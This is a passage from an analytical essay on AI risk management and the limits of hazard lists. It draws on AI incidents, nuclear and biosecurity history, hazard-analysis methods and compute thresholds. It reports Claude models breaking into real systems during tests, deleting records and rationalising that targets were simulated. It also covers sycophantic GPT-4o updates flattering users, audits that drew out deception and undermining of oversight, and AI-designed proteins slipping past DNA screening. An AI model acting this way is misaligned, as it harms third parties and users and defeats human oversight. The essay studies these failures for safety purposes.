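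So far the harm has been much smaller than the models' cyber abilities suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term, because attackers need time to adopt a tool and the released model's safeguards may have limited the harm.

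### Break-ins during tests

Models also did damage while companies were testing them. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and four Claude models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then gained access to a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

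Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview in April, lists six of the eight pathways in the August report. None of the six describes a model that breaks into a stranger's computers because it is too intent on finishing an exercise. Anthropic considered the six pathways sufficiently representative and put the overall risk at "very low".

One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, three months before Anthropic published the list, when the early version of Opus 4.6 got into outside systems. Anthropic did not find the transcript until August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, found three incidents but missed the January one. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts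 and found nothing else as severe. The list was incomplete partly because Anthropic had not read evidence that already existed.

Anthropic argues that the incidents do not represent a new kind of misalignment. It attributes them to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in order to complete a task, and to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that its targets were real. Earlier system cards had described milder examples of both. If Anthropic is right, it knew about the hazard but underestimated its severity. A stricter reading would count the hazard as unlisted, because no listed pathway led from this behaviour to this harm.

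What happened next supports the stricter view. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never given a model an exercise with conflicting signs of whether the target was real and no solution within the exercise's bounds. After the incidents it built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The behaviour was easy to measure once somebody had thought of the situation. Two newer models still took such an action about 30% of the time, though only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true here.

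Anthropic also changed its classification as it learned more. On July 30 it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that account after finding that Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

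A misconfigured test cannot fully explain this behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Similar behaviour has appeared in tests by separate organisations, so it is harder to dismiss as one partner's mistake.

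The incidents caused limited damage. Anthropic calls them serious, but found no evidence that the models hid their actions, worked together or had goals beyond the exercise.

### Flattery and emotional reliance

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an ordinary update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28. Exposure was short but wide, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

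None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company tested for severe risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, for malicious use, and for bad answers to questions about suicide and health. It also ran a small trial comparing the new version with the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

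A few experts' informal impressions were more useful here than the formal tests. One success does not show how reliable such impressions are, since experts may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI nevertheless promised to let such impressions block future releases.

The cause of the sycophancy resembled the problem of combinations that makes an inventory unworkable. OpenAI had made several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

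The tests did not cover sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to a model at the expense of other people or of their own wellbeing, but none of that work had become part of the release process.

Another six months passed before OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced in October that the company would add emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide. To do this, OpenAI had to define unhealthy attachment, check the definition with clinicians and create a new set of test conversations. Clinicians who judged the same responses on mental health, reliance and suicide still agreed only 71% to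 77% of the time.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 750,000 people out of 500 million. A problem that is rare in a sample of conversations can therefore involve a great many people, though the estimate does not measure how many of them come to harm or how many would have been just as lonely without ChatGPT. OpenAI also acknowledged that even a year earlier it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The hazard grew because users changed their habits, which a study of the model alone would not have revealed.

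### Persuasion, on and off the list

In a different kind of case, OpenAI took persuasion off its list of dangers without claiming to have solved it. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. As Mowshowitz quotes it, a model would reach the Critical level if it could persuade "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest.

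The company dropped the category on April 15, 2025. It argued that persuasion did not meet the new framework's criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its rules against using its products to manipulate political views, its monitoring for influence operations, and its support for laws and technical standards for tracing where content comes from.

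Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that detects manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the danger of persuasion while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, objected that persuasion might be especially dangerous for children or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk less priority just as their models come closer to posing it.

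An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than a weapon, so terms of use are a reasonable way to deal with it. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT that gives some support to the point about ambiguity, in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A test of persuasive skill alone would not distinguish this from propaganda.

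Persuasion fails the rule that a harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, because people can usually correct the effects of propaganda. Mowshowitz objects that a sufficiently persuasive system could convince people that nothing needed correcting, which would make the harm irremediable in practice. His argument depends on models becoming far more persuasive than he claims any are today. That possibility is a reason to keep monitoring persuasion, but OpenAI had removed it even from its second tier of research topics.

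The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached users within ten days of this decision. Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have prevented it, since a persuasion test checks whether a model can change people's minds, and GPT-4o was mostly agreeing with them. Still, persuasion and sycophancy both concern what a model does to the person using it, and OpenAI's formal list of severe risks no longer included any risk of that kind.

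Persuasion returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The framework describes levels of ability for the other three categories but not for this one, which it calls exploratory. The EU code that the framework follows names manipulation as a risk, which probably explains the return better than any new discovery about models. In this case, a hazard's place on a list depended on how a company defined severe harm and on what regulators required. Misuse continued meanwhile, and Anthropic's September 2026 report on malicious operations lists influence operations as one of its seven areas.

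### What these cases can support

By this count, the foreseen cases were biology and the cyberattack risk that OpenAI forecast. Mythos Preview's hacking skill and the break-ins were known hazards that proved stronger than expected, and the tests did not cover sycophancy or emotional reliance. The proportions mean very little. When a developer foresees a hazard and prevents the harm, there may be no event to count, so the count under-represents successes. It also omits hazards that nobody has noticed. Moving the break-ins to another class would also change the result considerably.

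In every case somebody had thought of the hazard, but that knowledge did not lead to an adequate test or rule. This supports the defenders of lists, because companies can fix such failures by reading their own records, listening to their own experts and borrowing from each other's lists. These cases do not show that unimagined hazards are rare. People recognise an event as a surprise by fitting it to an idea they already have, so they might mistake unfamiliar kinds of damage for bad luck.

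None of the unlisted hazards in these cases has caused harm close to the level in the Preparedness Framework, and none appears to have reached even the Frontier Governance Framework's lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The lower definition, however, requires the harm to come from a single incident, so it can miss a large total from many small ones. Suppose a model's bad advice led to the death of one user in a million over a year. That would be 500 deaths among 500 million users, but no single incident would exceed 50. Each death would have several possible causes, so it would be difficult even to establish that the model was responsible. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the absence of a reported catastrophe is better evidence against sudden disasters than against harm spread thinly over many people.

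Even for sudden disasters, a few quiet years are weak evidence. If catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

P(none) = e^(−*rt*)

Three years without a catastrophe barely help distinguish between rates that differ by a factor of 100. If catastrophes happen once every ten years on average, the chance of three years without one is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. If they happen once every thousand years, the chance is 99.7%. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should, after three years without a catastrophe, think the lower one about 57% likely.

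### Nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty fifty years ago in estimating the chance of accidents that had not yet happened. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which a team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen produced for the US government, was the first full attempt for commercial reactors. The team used event trees, which start from a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system then works. They combined these with fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its possible causes. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident, and adding up the dangerous branches gives the total.

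The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Their summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. But an accident that nobody draws on the tree adds nothing to the total, so the method in effect gives it a probability of zero.

In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis held that event trees and fault trees can never be complete in a strict mathematical sense. Analysts could aim only for reasonable assurance that what they left out was small, which amounts to the completeness assumption. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

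Lewis's group considered the trees a great advance on earlier practice and urged the NRC to use them more, especially to decide which safety problems deserved attention. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk.

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania combined all three. After a routine disturbance, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

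Rasmussen's team had considered a stuck valve and a small loss of coolant. They had paid much less attention to the possibility that operators would deliberately turn down a safety system that was working properly. In the terms used above for AI, the accident combined a listed hazard with an unlisted one, and the reactor would not have been destroyed without both.

A valve of the same kind had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators recognised the problem in time to prevent damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send customers new instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. As with Anthropic's January transcript, the event was on record, but the people who needed to learn from it had not yet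 done so.

The NRC kept the trees and added other protections. In 1979, following a recommendation from Lewis's group, it began a programme that searches reports from working plants for precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had gone wrong. Precursors are much more common than meltdowns, so they provide evidence about meltdowns before one happens. Analysts also added whole categories of hazard to the trees. Plant-by-plant studies during the 1990s found that at some plants fires or earthquakes contributed about as much risk of core damage as failures inside the plant. A list of hazards can therefore have a large gap even after years of careful work by specialists.

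The NRC's guidance on uncertainty, first issued in 2009, divides the risks that a model omits into known risks that the analysts left out and risks that nobody knows about. Analysts can often deal with the known risks by showing that even a pessimistic estimate of them is small. For the unknown ones, the NRC relies on safety margins and on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that do not all depend on the same assumptions. The NRC does not base its decisions on the calculated risk alone.

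AI developers can copy the practice more easily than they can produce comparable numbers. Reactors of similar design run for decades, operators have to report what goes wrong, and physics limits what can happen inside the building. A language model may be replaced within a year, so its developer has much less time to collect precursors and may learn little from them about the next model.

### Biosecurity

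In biosecurity, lists of hazards often have legal force. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", dangerous pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register and submit to inspection. Many countries also restrict exports of listed organisms. Lists suit these purposes because inspectors and customs officers need to know exactly what the rules cover.

A committee of the US National Academies led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman argued in *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) that a list of dangerous organisms was too narrow a way to think about the threat. Such a list covers only known dangers. Advances in biology were making it possible to modify organisms, build them from their genetic sequence and interfere with the body's chemistry, so a future threat might not involve any listed agent. The committee recommended paying attention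 to the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous and to how new technology could alter them. It wanted governments to recognise the limits of lists but did not ask them to stop using lists.

US policy has partly shifted from listing dangerous organisms to also considering dangerous properties. In 2012 the government introduced extra oversight for research that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective. Experiments on unlisted agents fell outside the policy, however dangerous their effects. Guidance for companies that make DNA to order has gone further. In 2010 the government recommended that they check orders against the controlled agents. A 2023 revision extended the advice to any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, including sequences from organisms not on the controlled list.

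These checks still depend on recognising a known sequence, so they can miss a protein that AI has redesigned with a different one. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI design software to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern. The new versions were meant to keep the original structure and function, but the work took place entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins. Some of the programs that companies use to screen orders missed many of the altered versions.

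The software failed even though all the proteins were on the list, because it identified them by their sequence rather than by what they do, which is what makes them dangerous. A complete list can therefore fail if its users recognise each entry only in the form they first saw. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI can have the same fault, since a model that refuses a familiar request may answer it when it is reworded.

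Wittmann and colleagues told the makers of the screening software about the problem before publishing and worked with them on improvements. The improved programs caught, on average, about 97% of the altered versions judged most likely to work. The repair was quick because the researchers knew what they were protecting and could generate as many test cases as they needed. The repair would not help much against a harmful protein unlike anything on the list, since the software would have nothing to compare it with.

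## How to look for hazards that nobody listed

A developer can keep its short list of dangers and also pay people to find more. This middle position requires neither an inventory of what the model knows nor a claim that the list is complete. The developer commits to searching regularly for unlisted hazards, as the EU code already requires, and to acting on the results. In the earlier sum, finding a hazard only moves some risk from the unlisted part to the listed part. The total doesn't fall until the developer tests for the hazard and guards against it.

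Some search methods need only a few experts and a diagram, some need a working model, and some need millions of users. Because they start from different material, they tend to miss different hazards.

### Guide words

Safety engineers start looking for hazards before a system is built. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that engineers first describe the system and its surroundings, then identify its hazards and the events through which those hazards could cause harm. They record these in a hazard log, which tracks the hazards that still need attention. Such a log might have helped OpenAI, whose staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but had no release test for it.

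*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the main techniques for filling such a log. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in it. The team then looks for possible causes and consequences of each departure from the intended behaviour. In a looser version, the team asks "what if" questions and uses prompts about timing, amount and the like.

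Suppose volunteers run a greenhouse where a program reads a moisture sensor and opens a valve, letting water flow from the mains through a tank of liquid fertiliser to the plants. The volunteers apply guide words to the flow of water. "No" flow means the plants dry out, and "more" flow means the floor gets wet. "Reverse" flow means fertiliser could run back into the tap visitors drink from if the mains pressure drops. The volunteers would probably have thought of the dry plants without the guide words, but they might well have missed the risk of fertiliser in the drinking water.

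The team starts with a description of how the system should behave and produces a table of departures from it, with their causes, consequences and existing protections. The team can miss anything the description leaves out. For example, if the description omits the water's temperature, the team won't apply the word "more" to it and ask what happens if the water is too hot.

General-purpose models fit this method badly because nobody specified their individual abilities, so there is often no intended behaviour to depart from. Ziosi and colleagues note that complex, general-purpose systems strain techniques developed for bounded, predictable ones. But developers do decide which tools a model can use, who has access to it and how long it may work unsupervised. A team could apply "more" to the time unsupervised and ask what a model might do in a month that it couldn't do in an hour. According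 to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, and give less systematic attention to how people deploy them.

Other techniques work backwards from a harmful event. In a fishbone analysis, the team draws the event as the head of a fish and its possible causes as the bones. This can reveal a new route to a harm that somebody has already named, but it can't identify a harm that nobody has named. Teams can also start from published catalogues of AI risks. These reduce blind spots, but Ziosi and colleagues report that they may give a misleading impression of completeness.

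### How a system of people and machines can lose control

Checking each part of a system for faults will not reveal harm that comes from parts working as designed but interacting badly. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses this by treating safety as a matter of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages. Analysts start with the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, teams and programs, and what information comes back. Next they take each control action and look for ways in which it could be unsafe:

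- the controller does not take the action when it should;
- the controller takes the action when doing so causes a hazard;
- the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out how each of these could come about.

In the greenhouse, one control action is opening the valve. The program might leave it closed when the plants are dry, open it when the soil is already wet, open it hours late or leave it open all night. The analysts then ask why the program would water wet soil. Perhaps a volunteer moved the pot with the sensor next to a heater. The sensor correctly reports dry soil in that pot, the program correctly opens the valve, and the other plants drown. An inspection of the sensor, valve and program would find nothing wrong.

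The analysis still depends on the losses people listed at the start. If the volunteers listed only dead plants and wasted water, they would have no reason to consider a visitor slipping on the wet floor.

At an AI company, one control action is withdrawing a faulty update. Managers might fail to withdraw it, withdraw a harmless update that users depend on, act days late, or restore the faulty update before anyone has found the fault. These failures can happen whatever is wrong with the update. The company could therefore discover that nobody has authority to withdraw an update at a weekend, even if it hasn't foreseen sycophancy or any other particular hazard. Not having to foresee the hazard is an advantage over the methods that begin with a model's abilities.

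Some evidence suggests that STPA is worth the effort. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google judged that finding them at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but it made that judgement in hindsight, about a service whose purpose its engineers understood. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE, which accounts for the opacity of AI systems and uncertainty about their abilities. The paper's trial analyses revealed potential sources of harm in both development and operation.

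Mylius found that AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but describe no systematic method in detail. A systematic method records which questions the analysts asked, so outsiders can look for missing ones, though it can't show that the analysts asked every important question.

### Red teaming without a target

In ordinary red teaming, testers try to make a model do something specific, such as explain how to attack a computer. Open-ended red teaming has no such target, so testers might find a new domain of harm or a new route to harm in a familiar one. For example, if a model can accept much longer prompts than before, users can teach it more in one conversation, which may change what it can do in a domain the developer has already tested.

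*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives full marks only if a company promises to search for unknown risks before release, through a dedicated process with one internal team and one external team. The company would also have to say how much time, access and money the teams get, what expertise they need, and why all this is enough.

None of the 12 companies came close to meeting this criterion. The next table shows their scores on it, on watching for new risks after release, and overall.

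| Company | Finding unknown risks before release | Watching for new risks after release | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |
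| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The few companies that scored above zero in the first column earned their points more for hints than for plans. Amazon mentions internal and external testers who give it "early insights into emerging critical capabilities", but doesn't commit to looking for new kinds of risk. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", and G42, an Emirati company, suggests that red teaming might find some. OpenAI would have scored higher with the first version of its framework, in which it acknowledged that its risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

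The criterion makes up 20% of the marks for identifying risks, which make up a quarter of the total. A company could therefore go from zero to full marks on it and raise its overall score by only five percentage points. Anyone who thinks most of the danger lies outside the list should look at this score separately.

The assessors graded what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it, because the May 2025 version of its policy, which they assessed, doesn't mention the practice. Companies may well be searching more than the table shows. But a company can quietly drop a search it never promised, and is most likely to do so when rushing to release a model.

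The assessors also checked whether companies commit to updating their threat models when red teaming finds something new, and the scores on this related criterion are more worrying. Eleven companies scored 0% and NVIDIA scored 10%. Without such updates, a tester could discover a new hazard without the company adding it to its list.

### Models that explore other models

Skilled testers are expensive, and a model can try far more things than they can. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune have one model act as a scientist and test a subject, which is either another model or a copy of itself. The scientist starts from a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it sees a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answers.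 It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times, and the system records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not make the replacement.

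The researchers asked human reviewers to check the results. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their marks largely agreed with the automatic ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic marking was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with the reviewers on tasks they rated very difficult. This weakness matters because a dangerous new ability is more likely to appear in a very difficult task than in an easy one.

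The search was also far from finished. About 27% of the rounds over the whole run produced something new, and the rate was still around 20% after 5,000 rounds. Repeated runs ended with similar collections of tasks, but this was partly because GPT-4o tends to propose certain kinds of tasks. When the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including many unusual combinations of topics that GPT-4o had not proposed. The researchers recommend using several different models as scientists, which should help as long as the models don't all tend to propose the same kinds of tasks.

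This method produces a list of abilities, but somebody still has to decide which are hazards. The experiments also used single exchanges of text, so they could not show what a model might do over hours with tools.

Anthropic developed a program called Petri that looks for bad behaviour instead of abilities. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of something to investigate. An auditor model then invents a realistic situation and holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing users and tools. A judge model scores each transcript on several aspects of safety, and people read the most worrying ones. In a pilot with 111 seeds and 14 leading models, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

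Petri has grown since its release in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and further measures to keep models from noticing that they are being tested. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a collaboration with the AI Security Institute's red team and comes with more than 170 seeds. Anthropic reports using Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

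An auditor can take a conversation somewhere nobody planned, so Petri may well find surprises. But every audit starts from a seed, an idea that a person wrote down, and Meridian Labs presents the program as a way to test "concrete alignment hypotheses". The seeds are therefore another list, although much longer than the list of dangers in a safety framework. Anthropic did not anticipate the 2026 break-ins, even though it had already been using Petri for months.

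### Learning from use

Fifty testers who each spend 40 hours with a model put in 2,000 hours, while 500 million users who each spend one minute with it in a week put in more than 8 million. Users also have purposes that no tester would think of, so some hazards will appear only after release.

A developer can look for unlisted hazards without having staff read everyone's conversations. For instance, a model can summarise each conversation without personal details and group similar summaries, and analysts can then look only at groups that include enough people. This works well for noticing a common use that nobody expected, such as a growing number of people asking for deeply personal advice. However, the minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare uses. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 people, they will miss a technique that 20 attackers share.

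Threat-intelligence teams look for those attackers directly. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, so they don't represent typical misuse. One finding changes a threat model without adding a domain to the list. In November 2025, the company described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it. An evaluator who had assumed that only states could run such campaigns would have to reconsider both the attacker and the threshold.

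Investigators gain this kind of knowledge only after people have been harmed. For example, a group in the report that Anthropic links to Russian espionage took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. A company's investigators also learn mostly from activity on its own systems, so they miss what attackers do with stolen or published model weights.

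Public records such as the AI Incident Database cover more companies, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports. The recorded incidents may be those that attracted the most attention, not necessarily the most likely or most severe. Of the 12 companies in the table, only Meta commits in its framework to looking for new risks after release and adding them to its threat models.

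Learning from use works only if people survive the first occurrence and notice it. If investigators need five similar cases to see a pattern, they could learn from $10,000 frauds after $50,000 in losses, but even one engineered pandemic would be too many. People can also fail to notice an occurrence even when the harm is small. Anthropic had a record of its January break-in for about seven months before it found the transcript.

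### Whether searchers would recognise what they find

In all these methods, a person or a model eventually has to look at something and decide whether it matters. A search can therefore fail even after it has produced the evidence. Suppose automated audits bring out half of a model's unlisted hazards, the judge passes on 60% of those, and the people who read the transcripts recognise 80% of what they see. The developer then finds

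0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24%

of the hazards. If it ran enough audits to bring out every hazard, and the judge and the readers kept making the same kinds of mistake, it would still find only 48%. Petri's judge scores transcripts on aspects of safety that people chose in advance, so a transcript could be alarming in some other way and never reach a reader. In this way the search inherits some of the blindness of the people who designed it.

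Defenders of searching can reply that it is easier to recognise a hazard than to predict one. For example, the testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update did not need to predict its sycophancy first. The automated explorer described above depends on its designers' similar claim that it is often easier to recognise a successful solution than to produce one.

The comparison with solving tasks is only partly convincing, because someone marking a solution knows what the task was, while someone reading a transcript hasn't been told what would count as dangerous. A software engineer may see nothing odd in a conversation about fermentation that would worry a microbiologist. Recognising a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. For example, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

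Recognition does get easier as a hazard comes closer to causing harm. An ability may look harmless in a list of thousands but worse in a transcript of an attack, and once people are ill, the harm is visible without a threat model. The reply is therefore strongest for discovery after release, which is also when the most harm is done before anyone learns of the hazard. If a hazard could kill thousands of people the first time it occurs, the developer has to recognise it early, when it is hardest to see.

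Using more varied searchers helps find unlisted hazards. Two searches that each find 24% of the hazards together find about 42% if they miss hazards independently, but only 24% if they miss the same ones. A developer therefore gains more from adding a second team with different training, or a scientist model from another company, than from giving the same searchers more hours.

A developer can also tell searchers to report anything they can't explain, as Mowshowitz recommends for Anthropic's monitors. This makes it less important to know in advance what a hazard looks like, but it produces false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real hazard, and readers flag 8 of those along with 5% of the harmless ones. They will flag about 508 transcripts, and only about 1 in 64 of those will contain a real hazard. Experts have to work out whether and how each one could lead to serious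 harm, so the number of hazards a developer can add to its list depends on how much of their time it is willing to pay for.

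## Limits that do not depend on a list

Even a well-funded search for hazards will miss some. A developer can try to reduce those too with general limits on, for example, the model's overall capability or how many people can use it.

### Whether a weak model is weak at everything

Causing mass harm is difficult, so a model that fails at every other difficult task is unlikely to manage it, even in a way nobody has thought of. For the same reason, people don't worry that a spelling checker will cause a catastrophe, although its makers never listed the ways it might. For a language model, this inference depends on whether abilities at different tasks are correlated.

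To a large extent, a model's different capabilities rise together. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared publicly available models on standard benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and found that a single common factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. The index that Anthropic used to track progress up to Mythos Preview relies on the same pattern. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a statistical method called item response theory places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that analysts can estimate a model's overall score from any subset of the benchmarks. This would work badly if skill in mathematics were unrelated to skill in coding.

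A low overall score is more reassuring the further it puts a model's likely abilities below the dangerous level. Suppose abilities follow a bell curve across models, each ability is measured in standard deviations from the average model, and each untested ability becomes dangerous at level 2. If the common factor explains 80% of the variance, a model with general score *g* has an expected level of √0.8 × *g* in an untested ability. Its actual level will typically differ from that by √0.2, or about 0.45.

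| General score *g* | Chance that one untested ability is dangerous | Chance that at least one of 100 is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 in a million | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 49% |
| 2 | 32% | Almost certain |

The last column assumes that the 100 abilities vary independently around the general level. A model far below the danger level is very probably safe in all of them, but a model one step closer may well have a dangerous one. The result is also sensitive to the assumption that the factor explains 80% of the variance. If it explained only half, even the average model would have a 21% chance of at least one dangerous ability.

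The common factor could easily explain a smaller share of the variation in unlisted abilities. Benchmarks cover only skills that somebody thought worth measuring. Mixing very weak and very strong models in one sample also makes almost any two skills appear to rise together, so the common factor should explain less among the leading models alone.

Those models can have very uneven abilities. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cyberattack but fell short on all four tests for that level in biology. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) points out that an AI system does not have to match every human ability to be very dangerous, only to surpass enough of them. He adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to other work, so a model's abilities partly reflect its developer's choices. Specialised systems are even more uneven.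 For example, the protein-design programs that got past DNA screening would fail almost any general test.

A general limit therefore has to leave a wide margin, and it does not cover specialised systems. Within those bounds, the inference is good, and it explains why developers had little reason to fear unlisted hazards in the models of ten years ago.

### Thresholds for computing power

Two laws already use a general measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of models above that threshold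 must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

Engineers estimate the operations with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

During training, the computer does about two operations per weight for each token to make a prediction and about four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^25, operations.

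The thresholds in both laws determine which developers have to look for danger, but neither law forbids training a larger model. Regulators can apply the thresholds before anyone has identified a hazard. The thresholds are also easy to check early, since a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use.

But computing power is a rough proxy for ability, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations per training run, many of them far fewer. These include models that advanced the frontier. Unless later training brings their totals above that threshold, some of the most capable models in the world fall outside California's definition. Two models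 trained with the same amount of computing power can also differ enormously in their ability in one subject, as the experiments with filtered training data showed.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

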